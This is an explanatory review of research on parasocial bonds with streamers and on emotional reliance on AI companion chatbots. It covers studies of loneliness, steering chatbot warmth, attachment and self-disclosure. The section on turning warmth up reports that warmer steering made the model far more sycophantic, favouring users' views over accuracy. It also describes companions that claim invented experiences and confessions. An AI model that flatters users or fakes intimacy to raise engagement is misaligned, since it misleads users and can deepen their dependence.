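Designers also cannot predict from the strength of a bond what would happen if they made the app colder. If compulsive use causes the bond, weakening the bond would not reduce the compulsive use, and if the bond improves well-being, users would lose some of that benefit. To find out, researchers would have to randomly vary the companion's warmth and track the same users' well-being and control over their use for weeks.

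## Being answered: scarce attention from streamers and constant attention from AI

Almost everything a companion offers, including warmth, reaches the user through its replies. A reply can strengthen a bond in three steps. Suppose the streamer with 5,000 viewers does pick out Ines's message about her driving test. When he reads her name aloud, she knows she has his attention for a few seconds. If he adds that nerves ruined his own first test, she may also feel that he has understood why she wrote. Once he has answered her, she has some reason to expect he will again. She is then more likely to come back and write something more personal, which gives him more to respond to.

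The second step is perceived responsiveness, which psychologists have studied in couples, roommates, and doctors and their patients. *Parasocial Relationships with Live Streamers*, a master's thesis by Zeimet (2025), summarises this research, which found that people's well-being depends more on how much understanding they perceive from the other party than on how much that party visibly shows.

An AI companion changes all three steps. It replies to everyone, so a reply to Ines is no sign that she stood out. It has time to respond to every detail she mentions, which makes it easier for her to feel understood. And she never has to wonder whether her next message will get an answer.

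### When a streamer answers

Researchers tested the first step in an online experiment with 251 people. They varied whether a streamer addressed viewers individually, as a group or not at all, and whether he responded to chat messages. Parasocial interaction was stronger when he addressed viewers more individually and when he responded to the chat. The experiment covered only one session, so it can't show that this attention leads to a lasting bond.

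Evidence on lasting bonds is weaker. *When Fantasy Feels Too Real*, a paper on deep attachment to media figures, reports that adolescents who interact with a favourite on Twitter through retweets or responses tend to have stronger parasocial relationships. But the most devoted fans probably also write the most. In *Predictors of parasocial interaction and relationships in live streaming*, McLaughlin and Wohn used a survey to compare how well characteristics of the streamer, of the viewer, and of the viewer's behaviour in the relationship predicted both outcomes. The streamer's characteristics were the most important for both, so who the streamer is seems to matter a great deal, whether or not they reply.

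Sherrick, Smith and Hou reached a similar conclusion about streamers' success. In their experiment, viewers who could see and hear the streamer enjoyed the stream more and were more willing to support it. Their content analysis of real streams also found that streamers who appeared on camera had more viewers and followers, even after accounting for whether they named viewers. However, these measures of success don't show how strong a bond viewers feel, and a streamer with a huge audience can't name most of its members.

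*The Spread of Virtual Gifting in Live Streaming* (2025) cites earlier research which found that most of a Twitch audience watches without writing in the chat, which gives the streamer nothing to answer. If these viewers form bonds with the streamer, they do so while seeing other people get replies.

In *People perceive parasocial relationships to be effective at fulfilling emotional needs*, Lotun, Lamarche and colleagues (2024) asked 1,688 participants to rate four people: someone close to them, an acquaintance, the YouTuber they felt they knew best, and a YouTuber they hardly knew. Participants rated the YouTuber they knew best above the acquaintance at meeting emotional needs, such as cheering them up when sad, and felt closer to the YouTuber. They did not consider the YouTuber more responsive. A later passage in the paper suggests that they did, but the researchers found no significant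 difference when they tested this. Participants rated the person close to them highest on all three measures.

Ten YouTubers had recruited these participants through their videos, so most were probably fans already. Lotun and colleagues found the same pattern among 501 British and American adults from a survey platform, all of whom had a strong parasocial relationship of some kind. The comparison still favours YouTubers because it is between a favourite and someone the participant is not close to. Participants also reported what they believed would comfort them, which may differ from what actually does. But people apparently don't need to feel especially well understood by a media figure to find that person comforting.

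Perceived responsiveness can also change when the other party has done nothing. In a third study by Lotun and colleagues, 896 people wrote about a time when someone close had either hurt or supported them, and then rated their favourite YouTuber. Among people with high self-esteem, those who had recalled being hurt saw the YouTuber as more responsive, even though the YouTuber had not answered anybody. How well users feel an AI companion understands them may likewise depend partly on what happened to them that day.

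For a thesis, Zeimet surveyed 94 stream viewers about both receiving replies and feeling understood. Three items covered whether the streamer acknowledged the viewer, answered their messages and mentioned them by name. Another seven came from a standard scale of perceived responsiveness. The first three partly formed a separate group, which suggests that the two experiences overlap but are not the same, but Zeimet combined all ten items into one score. Viewers with higher scores were more committed to the streamer only if they were insecurely attached, meaning they tended to worry about abandonment or feel uneasy about closeness. The study needed at least 179 participants to detect a medium-sized effect, so this result is little more than a lead for further research.

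### Feeling heard by an AI

An experiment with chatbots came closer to separating being answered from feeling understood. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 1,381 people to talk for 15 minutes with one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4. One was a caring companion called Jessie. Another was a formal assistant that helped with any topic but gave no emotional responses. The third converted units, did basic arithmetic and corrected grammar, and politely declined everything else.

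On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell by 8.7 points among people who talked to Jessie and by 2.1 among those who talked to the assistant. It did not fall among those who talked to the limited chatbot, which also replied to their messages, so a reply alone was not enough to reduce loneliness. Participants also rated how heard they felt, with items such as "The chatbot put itself in my shoes", and the averages were 71 for Jessie, 25 for the assistant and 12 for the limited chatbot. In the researchers' analysis, feeling heard accounted for more than twice as much of Jessie's advantage as the chatbot's conversational skill did.

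That analysis can't prove that feeling heard was the cause. Participants rated how heard they felt at the same time as their loneliness, so people whose mood had improved for some other reason may have given Jessie higher ratings. Jessie also differed from the other chatbots in several ways at once, including its name and the topics it would discuss.

In an earlier experiment from the same paper, loneliness fell by 9.9 points among participants who believed the chatbot was a person, compared with 6.8 among those who knew it was a chatbot. The same words may help more when they seem to come from a human. But only 37% of those the researchers tried to deceive believed they were talking to a person, and the analysis left out the rest. Those who remained had also started out lonelier, so their loneliness had more room to fall.

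De Freitas and colleagues then had people talk to Jessie for 15 minutes a day for a week. Loneliness fell from an average of 36.6 before each conversation to 30.7 after it. A comparison group that only answered the loneliness questions once a day was somewhat lonelier than Jessie's users were just after a conversation. But the group's loneliness declined at about the same pace over the week, so there was no sign that the companion's daily relief built up.

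### Why a less attentive human did better

A two-week trial tested whether such relief lasts. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to text another new student every day, to text a chatbot called Sam, or to write a one-sentence journal entry. The researchers used principles from relationship research to design Sam to listen, validate feelings and check in. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer and by about 2% in each of the other groups. Students sent eight to ten messages a day whether they were texting a peer or Sam, so the amount they wrote does not explain the difference.

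A lack of empathy does not explain why the chatbot, Sam, eased loneliness less than a human stranger did. According to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, Sam's messages contained more signals of understanding and care than the human partners' messages, but students were more likely to return such signals when their partner was human. Students who talked to Sam also reported less negative mood than those who kept a journal. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suspects that companionship depends partly on giving support, because this makes people feel that they matter.

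Li's explanation is plausible, but the trial did not test it separately. Unlike Sam, a student at the same university may become a friend, introduce other friends or turn up in a lecture. Sam also ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model now well out of date, and a better one might have been more convincing. The psychologist Nicholas Epley, quoted in Fortune (2026), doubts that conversation with a chatbot gives people "that sense of being known by another person" at all. The high ratings for Jessie count against a strong version of this claim, since users evidently can feel heard by software. But feeling heard for 15 minutes may still do less for someone than being known by a person who will remember them next month.

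The two sets of results are compatible because De Freitas and colleagues measured loneliness immediately after a conversation, whereas Li, Folk and colleagues measured it before the study and again on day 15. When the trial ended, the students with a human partner were the most likely to continue, followed by those with Sam and then the journal writers. Evidently, people can prefer to return to a partner whose replies are less reliable and less caring. UBC Psychology cautions that new students have many chances to meet people, and that a companion might do more for someone isolated, such as an elderly person living alone.

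### Turning warmth up and down

Sam and Jessie were designed to be warm, so we can't tell from their users what a slightly colder version would have done. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied an AI's warmth in small steps and followed users for four weeks. They called an AI at the warm end of the scale relationship-seeking. It jokes, expresses simulated emotions, claims to have had experiences, gradually reveals more about itself and signals that it is invested in the user.

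Instructions written in ordinary language control such behaviour only roughly, and a user can override them by asking the chatbot to be friendlier. Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector instead. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents the text so far as long lists of numbers. The researchers collected almost 16,000 training examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. They then searched for a list of numbers, v, that would make the warm replies more probable when added at one layer and the cold replies more probable when subtracted. If h is the model's own list at that layer, steering replaces it with

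h + λv

where λ sets the strength. At λ = 0 the model behaves normally. The trial used five settings: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The model was Llama-3.1-70B, which has downloadable weights and so allows this kind of intervention. In a preliminary study, 297 people confirmed that higher settings felt steadily more relationship-seeking, while the replies remained coherent.

In the main trial, 1,996 British adults talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of the five settings, to emotional topics or debates about British policy, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. About 91% stayed until the end. The table compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones, in points on a 100-point scale.

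| Measure | Warm minus cold, average over the month | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Warm settings' lead fell from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | Difference stayed stable |
| Perceived understanding | +10.3 | Fell at all settings, faster at warmer ones |
| Separation distress | +6.0 | Rose at all settings, faster at warmer ones |

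Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at the moderate warmth setting, λ = 0.5, and were lower at λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues suggest that excessive emotion and claims of human experience put people off. The study tested only five settings, so the true peak could lie anywhere in the region around 0.5. The typical model released in 2025 scored the equivalent of 0.28 on the same scale, not far below that region. Since engagement and attachment peaked together, a company that tuned its companion only for engagement could unintentionally maximise users' distress at parting.

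In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, separation distress, or how sad people felt to stop talking to the AI, rose by about 1.9 points a week on average. Perceived understanding, which combined feeling connected, feeling understood and feeling that the AI was aware of one's thoughts, fell by 1.7. The researchers contrast this with healthy human relationships, where novelty fades but attachment deepens because the relationship brings benefits.

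Two details make this less alarming. The question about separation distress asked whether participants felt sad that their conversations were "finished this week", and the rise came mainly from the last week, when they ended for good, so people may have been reacting to the ending rather than becoming steadily more attached. The warm chatbots also kept most of their lead in perceived understanding. The researchers' estimates imply that the lead shrank by only about two points between the first week and the last, from an average of ten.

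The steering vector changed sycophancy as well as warmth. In the researchers' tests, the share of answers that favoured the user's view over accuracy rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. The trial avoided these extremes, but its warmer chatbots were probably also more inclined to agree with users. Participants may therefore have become attached partly because the chatbot agreed with them. Memory made little difference to attachment, although participants clearly noticed when the chatbot had it.

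### Liking and wanting

Kirk and colleagues interpret their results with a distinction from addiction research. Liking is the pleasure someone gets from an experience, and wanting is the drive to seek it out again. The two usually go together but can separate, as when a smoker craves cigarettes that they hardly enjoy. The researchers used ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was as their measure of liking, and separation distress as their measure of wanting. They then sorted participants by whether each had gone up or down over the month:

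- both went up in 45% of participants
- both went down in 18%
- liking went up without wanting in 14%
- wanting went up while liking went down in 23%

Kirk and colleagues treat the last pattern as an early signal of dependency. They estimate that one additional person would show it for every 23 people who used a warm chatbot instead of a cold one. When the warm chatbot also discussed emotional topics, the estimate was one for every 11.

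Wanting may deserve more attention than liking. Ihssen and Wadsley (2021), in *A reward and incentive-sensitization perspective on compulsive use of social networking sites*, found that wanting predicted how often people checked these sites and how problematic their use was, whereas liking predicted neither. But a gap between wanting and liking does not by itself show addiction. In experiments with TikTok, such a gap appeared because people liked the app less, not because they wanted it more, and its size was unrelated to how addicted they said they were.

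Sadness at the end of a conversation is also an indirect measure of wanting, since people can be sad that something is over without trying to extend it. Two other results from the trial are closer to what people usually mean by wanting. Participants with warm chatbots rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future, a difference that did not appear among people who had talked to the chatbot only once. At the end of the month, 44% of participants said goodbye when they could have skipped it, though this was no more common at the warm settings overall than at the cold ones. None of this amounts to problematic use, and the trial gave participants little chance to lose control because they had only one short, paid session each weekday.

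Warm chatbots briefly improved people's mood more than cold ones did, but after a month there was no detectable difference in emotional health, loneliness or social connection. People who had discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who had debated policy. A companion can evidently become harder to give up without improving its user's life. Designers who only ask users whether they like the companion would miss this.

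### Does scarcity protect viewers or bind them?

The chatbots in these experiments, warm or cold, answered whenever people wrote to them, so the experiments can't show what happens when attention is scarce, as it is on a large stream. Scarcity could protect viewers, because someone who rarely gets an answer may stop expecting one and spend the evening elsewhere. It could also keep them watching, the way a slot machine's occasional, unpredictable payouts keep people playing.

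Large crowds tend to inhibit participation in Twitch streams, according to an analysis of 7,074 recordings described in the University of Miami's *Study finds big crowds hurt live-stream engagement* (2025). Kevin Hong, one of the researchers, blames the confusion of many people discussing different things at once, so the finding is only indirectly about replies. *Audience and Streamer Participation at Scale on Twitch* (2020), which drew on 12 million chat messages, likewise found the closest interaction between streamers and audiences in small "clique streams". In mid-sized streams, moderators and custom software had already made communication more formal.

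But a large audience puts off only some viewers. Bi, Yuan and Lee showed people simulated Twitch streams in which the same streamer either played the piano without interacting or chatted and responded to comments. They varied the displayed number of viewers and the speed of the comments. The University of Florida reports that when the audience was large, participants who were not lonely trusted the streamer less and were less inclined to watch again, while lonely participants reacted in the opposite way. If scarce attention protects viewers by putting them off, it may protect lonely viewers least. However, Bi, Yuan and Lee did not vary participants' chances of getting a reply, and a large audience can also suggest that a streamer is worth watching.

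The case for the slot machine comes mainly from research on learning. When the food stops, animals that used to receive it after an unpredictable number of attempts keep trying for longer than animals that received it every time. One likely reason is that they find it harder to notice the change. Ines would too. If each of her messages has a one in a hundred chance of a reply and she writes 120 in an evening, she will get no reply on about three evenings in ten (0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 0.30). She would have to send about 300 messages, or five hours' worth, before the chance of getting no reply through bad luck alone fell below 5%. Her companion app answers every message, so she would notice the first missing reply.

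There is little evidence from streams, and the closest concerns community gifts, which are subscriptions that one viewer buys for others in the chat. According to the American Marketing Association, in the five minutes after a gift, recipients had a 69% chance of sending an additional message to other viewers and a 35% chance of sending one to the streamer, relative to viewers who received nothing. An unexpected reward can evidently make people more active for a few minutes. But a gift has a cash value and comes from another viewer, and nobody compared it with a reward that recipients could predict.

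Scarce replies probably cause many viewers to stop watching, but may make a smaller number more attached, especially those who already badly want the streamer's attention. A survey of current viewers would miss the ones who left. To test this, researchers would have to randomly vary the chance of a reply and keep track of the viewers who leave.

Streamers' attention is scarce both because they are offline for most of the day, usually on a schedule viewers know, and because they answer only a few messages while live. The schedule is predictable and leaves viewers time for sleep and other people. The learning research gives no reason to think it binds viewers the way unpredictable replies might. A companion could copy the schedule, for example by ending conversations at an hour the user has chosen, without ignoring messages at random.

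Random silence would also mean something different from a companion. When the streamer passes over Ines's message, she can tell herself that he had 499 others to read. She can't explain her app's silence that way, and she might reasonably conclude that she had said something wrong.

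## Which people are most likely to become reliant

Researchers have looked mainly at loneliness, social anxiety, anxious attachment and age to explain why some users might worry more than others about, for example, a companion's missing reply.

A trait may make someone more likely to start using a companion app, to use it heavily, or to lose control of their use. A shy student might try the app because it feels easier than phoning a friend, talk to it for ten minutes a day and come to no harm. Many surveys combine these outcomes into a single score. In *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026) surveyed 666 Chinese adults. Their measure of dependence combined loss of control and displacement with feeling understood and using the companion to manage emotions, so someone could get a raised score through emotional reliance alone.

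### Compensation and its rival

According to the parasocial compensation hypothesis, people who get too little from their everyday relationships form bonds with media figures to make up for it. Such bonds are easy to start and carry little risk of rejection. Kurt, Bulut-Ateş and Doğanülkü (2026), in *Adaptation of Parasocial Relationships in Social Media Scale*, gave 674 Turkish students a translation of the PRISM scale and found that lonelier students reported stronger bonds. In their model, lonelier students use social media more, heavier use goes with lower satisfaction with life, and less satisfied students form stronger bonds. They don't claim to have shown that these happen in this order. They also think compensation is only part of the explanation, since students may follow creators to work out who they want to be.

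The rival hypothesis is that sociable people form more bonds of every kind. Someone who takes an interest in others and empathises easily may have many friends and also care about several streamers. If sociability is the main reason for parasocial bonds, people with good relationships should have the strongest ones, whereas if compensation is the main reason, people with poor relationships should. Each explanation could be true of different people, in which case the two patterns would partly cancel out and a survey might find no association.

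There is some support for both compensation and sociability. In *Where you lead, I will follow*, Degen, Pistoll and colleagues (2025) developed a questionnaire about involvement with influencers and gave it to 484 people. Anxious attachment was among the strongest predictors of involvement, which fits compensation. So was empathy with the influencer, which fits sociability better. People whose sense of self depended less on their close relationships also tended to be more involved.

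Compensation may also be a temporary response to a bad experience, not a lasting trait. When Lotun and colleagues asked people to recall being hurt by someone close, it was those with high self-esteem who then saw their favourite YouTuber as more responsive. A survey of traits would not identify these people as likely to compensate.

The evidence so far tends to support the idea that people use AI companions to compensate for a lack of social support, because several studies have found that people with less support are more interested in companion chatbots. But being interested in a companion is very different from using one in a problematic way.

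### Loneliness

Kurt and colleagues treated loneliness as a cause of parasocial bonds, while Liu and Lee (2024) treated it as a result. In Liu and Lee's survey of US residents, people who interacted more with influencers tended to be lonelier, and stronger parasocial relationships partly accounted for this association. Both studies questioned people only once, so the data can't show whether loneliness or the parasocial bond came first.

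Long-term studies of other media can better distinguish loneliness leading to problematic use from the reverse. In *Loneliness and Problematic Media Use*, Fam and Männikkö (2025) pooled 26 such studies of problematic internet, smartphone, social media and game use, which followed 24,798 people in total. Loneliness correlated with later problematic use (0.28) about as strongly as problematic use correlated with later loneliness (0.29).

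These correlations exaggerate the influence of each on the other. A student who is lonely in January may already have a problem with her phone in January, and habits tend to last. If she still has the problem in June, her loneliness need not have added anything to it. Fam and Männikkö therefore also estimated how well loneliness predicts later problematic use among people who started with the same level of it. One of their methods uses the formula

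β = (a − bc) / (1 − c²)

where a is the correlation between loneliness now and problematic use later, b is the correlation between problematic use now and later, and c is the correlation between loneliness and problematic use now. Suppose that a is 0.28, b is 0.60 and c is 0.32. Then β is (0.28 − 0.192) / (1 − 0.102), or about 0.10.

The pooled estimates were about 0.10 in both directions. If two people have equally problematic use today but one is a full standard deviation lonelier, the lonelier person would be expected to score only about a tenth of a standard deviation higher on problematic use later. Fam and Männikkö conclude that each problem can worsen the other, but these estimates suggest the effects are small. The result for loneliness also varied between studies, and a new study could plausibly find an effect anywhere from zero to about 0.23.

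None of those studies concerned AI. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, followed up 114 American adults who had taken part in a five-week experiment on AI in 2024. Loneliness at the start was almost unrelated to problematic AI use about 14 months later (a correlation of 0.03), but loneliness at the follow-up was related to it (0.29). Problematic use could have made people lonelier, or a recent loss, such as a divorce, could have led to both.

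The study included only 114 people, so its measured correlation of 0.03 is compatible with a true one anywhere between about −0.16 and 0.21. The 0.28 that Fam and Männikkö found for other media, before they controlled for earlier problems, is just outside that range. However, few participants had serious problems with AI, which makes any predictor look weaker. Suh and colleagues call their results on personal traits inconclusive.

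Less lonely users can also become reliant. *Irresponsible Counselors*, a 2026 paper on AI systems as advisers, cites a study of companion users that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely than other users but scored higher on problematic use. Screening only for loneliness would miss them. The companion might have made them less lonely, or they might never have been lonely.

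### Social anxiety

People with social anxiety fear that others will judge them badly, and watching a video lets them enjoy someone's company without having to say anything. De Bérail, Guillon and Bungener (2019) surveyed 932 people about YouTube and found that the more socially anxious ones had stronger parasocial relationships with YouTubers and were more likely to show signs of addiction to the site. People with stronger relationships also showed more signs of addiction, and the relationships statistically accounted for part of the association between social anxiety and addiction. The strength of the association between relationships and addiction varied with how socially anxious the viewer was.

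de Bérail and Bungener (2022), in *Parasocial relationships and YouTube addiction*, looked more closely at 370 college students and at 360 videos by 72 YouTubers. They distinguished three dimensions of the parasocial relationship. Students' social anxiety was associated with these dimensions, as was the YouTubers' habit of sharing their own feelings and judgements. Only one of the three dimensions went with more signs of addiction. Some aspects of a bond may therefore be harmless even in an anxious viewer, and a single score for bond strength would hide this.

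A survey of 239 people about bonds with celebrities gave a different result. In *Social media habits but not social interaction anxiety predict parasocial relationships*, Tatem and Ingram (2022) report that anxiety about social interaction was associated with some aspects of "parasocial love" but did not predict it. They tested this anxiety alongside social media engagement and addiction. If anxious people form these bonds because they spend more time on social media, accounting for that time could have hidden the role of anxiety.

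Chatbots offer socially anxious people conversation, which videos do not. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* (2026) lists the attractions: a chatbot is available on demand, does not directly judge the user and lets the user set the pace. Socially anxious people can also write to a companion without a stream's whole audience reading. This may not relieve them completely, since *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* describes some users who feel judged even by AI.

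There is less evidence that social anxiety leads to problems with AI. According to *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, surveys repeatedly find that socially anxious people report more problematic use, but do not show whether the anxiety or the problematic use came first. The scoping review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* found only three studies that measured dependence on AI as an emotional relationship, and only one reported a link with social anxiety. Practising difficult conversations with a companion might even make a person less anxious, but a one-off survey could not detect that change.

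### Anxious attachment

People with anxious attachment worry that those close to them will leave or don't really care. They often want more reassurance than a friend or partner can give. In Zeimet's small survey of stream viewers, replies from the streamer were associated with greater commitment only among insecurely attached viewers. An AI companion can offer reassurance at any hour, so it might suit such people especially well.

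In *Attachment Anxiety and Problematic Use of Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Heng and Zhang (2025) surveyed 504 people in China, most of them young adults. People with more anxious attachment reported more problematic use (a correlation of 0.48). The study measured problematic use with questions about loss of control, such as whether people had tried to reduce their use and failed.

The link between attachment anxiety and problematic use was stronger among people who considered AI more humanlike, which Heng and Zhang measured with statements such as "I think AI is alive". Their regression results imply that, among people who humanised AI much more than average, each extra point of attachment anxiety on a five-point scale went with about 0.42 extra points of problematic use, compared with about 0.10 among people who humanised it much less than average. When the researchers took into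 account how attached people felt to the chatbot, attachment anxiety still predicted problematic use in the first group, but no longer in the second.

So an anxious person who thinks of a chatbot as a tool may be at little extra risk. But people could also come to see a chatbot as more humanlike because they already depend on it. The survey can't rule this out or show that a less humanlike chatbot would protect anxious users.

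Heng and Zhang also found that emotional attachment to the chatbot correlated with problematic use at 0.80, whereas research on influencers found an average correlation of 0.33 between bonds with influencers and problematic social media use. Strong bonds might be much riskier with AI than with influencers. However, the 0.80 correlation comes from a single sample in one country, and participants' tendency to agree with any statement could have raised it too.

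Greenwood and Shang (2026), in *Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal*, found much weaker associations among 361 American chatbot users. More anxiously attached people were slightly more likely to find chatbots easier to talk to than humans (a correlation of 0.15), as were lonelier people (0.11), but neither group used chatbots more often or found them more comforting. Greenwood and Shang did not measure problematic use, so their results don't contradict Heng and Zhang's, but they suggest that anxious attachment is a poor guide to how much time someone spends with a chatbot.

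### Age

The best evidence on children and influencers is a survey of 800 Spanish minors, which apparently supplied the adolescent average in the meta-analysis by Li and colleagues. The participants, aged 8 to 16, each named a favourite influencer and rated statements about problematic use, such as whether they watched when they should have been sleeping or had stopped playing with friends to follow the influencer. Children who had their own phone or similar device reported more problematic use, and they tended to watch more and have stronger bonds with the influencer. Older children reported slightly more problematic use than younger ones, but the difference was only borderline significant. The researchers suggest that older children are more likely to own a device.

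The survey also covered active mediation, psychologists' term for talking with children about what they see. Here it meant that a parent explained the dangers of social media. Children whose parents did this more reported less problematic use (0.17 standard deviations less for each additional standard deviation of mediation) and less imitation of dangerous behaviour. They were also less likely to feel worse about themselves after watching. These associations were weaker among children with their own device.

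Children whose parents had forbidden a particular influencer reported more of all three problems, and the association with problematic use was about twice as strong as it was for active mediation. Limits on viewing time made no clear difference. Bans may provoke resistance, but parents may also impose them because a child already has a problem. Parents who explain dangers may also differ from other parents in many ways. A long-term study would help separate these explanations, and an experiment that gave some parents advice on how to talk about influencers would be better still.

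Active mediation, in which parents talk with their children about the media they use, may be harder with AI companions than with streamers. Parents can watch the same videos as their children, but a child's private conversation with an AI gives parents less to discuss unless the child shows it to them.

Young adults use AI more than older people do. In surveys cited by Greenwood and Shang, about a third of people aged 18 to 29 used chatbots daily, compared with 19% of those aged 50 to 64 and 7% of those over 65. In another survey, about a quarter of people aged 18 to 28 had used AI for friendship. In their own study, Greenwood and Shang compared people aged 18 to 24 with people aged 48 to 54. The younger group used chatbots more often and found them more comforting. They were also lonelier and more anxiously attached. Lonelier people tended to find chatbots easier to talk to in the younger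 group but not in the older one, although the difference between the groups was not quite statistically significant.

In the study by Suh and colleagues, however, older participants reported more problematic use (a correlation of 0.31), and age was the only personal characteristic that reliably predicted it. But only three of the 114 participants were under 26 and none was under 18, so the study provides no evidence about teenagers. The finding may not hold for older adults in general either, because these participants had volunteered for a study of AI. There is good reason to think that young people are more likely to start using AI for company, but little evidence so far that they are more likely to lose control of their use.

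### Motives may predict more than traits

Suh and colleagues found that people's reasons for using AI predicted problematic use better than most of their personal characteristics. They asked about these reasons at the end of the 2024 experiment, a year before they measured problematic use. People who gave any social reason, such as relieving loneliness, later scored about half a point higher on the five-point scale than people who gave none. The same was true of people who used AI to escape stress or responsibilities. These motives may matter more than loneliness itself because many lonely people never turn to a chatbot for company.

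Part of this result may come from how Suh and colleagues measured problematic use. They adapted a questionnaire that counts turning to AI to relieve anxiety or helplessness as a sign of a problem. They left out the question about failed attempts to cut down because another questionnaire in the survey covered similar ground. They also hadn't measured problematic use in 2024, so they couldn't check whether the people with social motives already had problems then. Fam and Männikkö's results show that this check can shrink an association considerably.

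The study may also have missed some of the people most at risk. Thirty-five people who completed the original experiment did not take part in the follow-up. They were younger and more impulsive than the rest, and 74% of them had reported a mental health condition, compared with 47% of those who stayed. Problematic use was rare overall, and only seven people scored above the midpoint of the scale, so the study mostly compares people with no problems and people with mild ones.

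The wish to start using a chatbot is the easiest of the three outcomes to predict. Younger people, and to a small extent lonely and anxiously attached people, find chatbots more appealing. Heavy use is harder to predict from emotional traits. In Greenwood and Shang's survey, men and younger people used chatbots more often, but loneliness and anxious attachment made no difference. Frequency also doesn't show why people use chatbots. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (2026) points out that people who use AI equally often may do so for casual enjoyment, for occasional reassurance or as their main way of coping with distress.

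Anxious attachment combined with a tendency to humanise AI may be the best predictor of harm, but the evidence comes mainly from one survey. The table rates how well each trait predicts strong bonds or problematic use. Research on other media is included as background, since most of it did not measure bonds with performers.

| Trait | Evidence on human performers | Evidence on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Moderate for stronger bonds, but the direction is unclear | Weak: goes with problematic use at the time, but did not predict it a year ahead |
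| Social anxiety | Moderate for YouTubers, mixed for celebrities | Weak: one-off surveys only |
| Anxious attachment | Moderate for involvement, little on loss of control | Moderate for problematic use among people who humanise AI, from one survey |
| Younger age | Weak: few studies compare age groups directly | Moderate for more frequent use, none for more problematic use |

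## How confiding and heavy use turn into reliance over time

Traits that people have before they start using a companion app, such as loneliness, predict later problems poorly. How people use the app may predict these problems better, because habits can reinforce themselves. Someone who writes to the app every day has more chances to mention something private, and may then find it easier to return to the app than to explain everything to a friend from the beginning. Several studies have now followed users for about a year, long enough to test parts of this account.

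### Who confides in whom

Self-disclosure means telling another person something private, such as a fear or a mistake. Friends usually take turns doing this. If Ines admits that she lied to her mother about passing her driving test, her friend may admit to something just as embarrassing. Each then knows something that could hurt the other, and they trust each other partly because neither has used it.

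Performers tell their audiences personal things, and the audiences mostly don't confide in return. A streamer who talks about his panic attacks risks mockery from strangers. A viewer may feel that she knows him well, although he knows almost nothing about her. She could reply by confiding something herself, but thousands of people would be able to read it.

When Ines confides in an AI companion, the companion has nothing of its own at risk. Relationship-seeking AI claims to have had experiences, so it may offer a confession in return, but nobody could use an invented confession against it. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, gives the lack of reciprocal disclosure as a reason such bonds might leave vulnerable people unsatisfied. Part of the app's appeal is that it won't be shocked or tell her mother. But Ines doesn't find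 out whether someone who knew about the lie would still like her, and the company may keep a record of what she wrote.

The Next Web (2026) reports that 23% of people under 30 say they have confided in a chatbot before telling a person. Some of them may have been rehearsing what they would tell a person, while others may have talked to the chatbot instead. In an experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, and the rest talked to an AI about something irrelevant. Those who had prepared were more likely to go on to have the real conversation.

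### Heavy use and companionship use

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a platform where people talk to characters that they or other users have created. Their study, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, was published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. Participants rated their well-being from 1 to 7 on six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, support and belonging. Some participants also donated their chats, in 237 files containing almost 465,000 messages.

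In the last preprint, well-being was 0.27 points higher for each standard deviation increase in how intensively people used chatbots. People who used them for companionship had lower well-being than other users who were equally intensive. The researchers identified companionship use in three ways, which produced groups of very different sizes.

| How companionship use was identified | How common it was | Association with well-being | Stronger with intensive use? | Stronger with more disclosure? |
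|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose, chosen from a list | 11.8% of participants | −0.48 | Yes | Yes |
| Participant's own description of the relationship | 51.0% of participants | −0.32 | No | No clear difference |
| Share of donated chats about companionship | 92.9% of donors had at least one | −0.27 | No clear difference | Not estimated |

The figure of −0.48 means about half a point on the seven-point scale. The result has the same direction on all three measures, so it is unlikely to come from the wording of one question. The findings about intensity and disclosure are less secure because both depend on the roughly 130 people who chose companionship as their main purpose.

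Among those people, disclosure made a considerable difference. The coefficients imply that companionship users who were one standard deviation more willing than average to confide scored 0.66 points lower than other users who were equally willing. Among people much less willing than average to confide, companionship users scored about the same as everyone else.

Among people who used chatbots mainly for purposes other than companionship, each standard deviation increase in intensity of use was associated with 0.30 points more well-being. For companionship users, this association was 0.31 points lower, which made it almost exactly zero. The gap between the groups was therefore wider among intensive users because well-being rose with intensity in the first group, while companionship users reported about the same well-being however intensively they used the chatbots.

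The way intensity was measured may also explain part of its association with well-being. The measure included hours of use, but also whether people were proud to tell others that they used chatbots and how many chatbots they felt at ease discussing private matters with. Someone ashamed of using chatbots would therefore score lower than someone who used them for the same number of hours and talked about it openly. In the donated chats, intensity had no clear association with well-being. However, the supplement to the published article, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), shows that donors disclosed more, had lower well-being and used chatbots less intensively than participants who kept their chats private.

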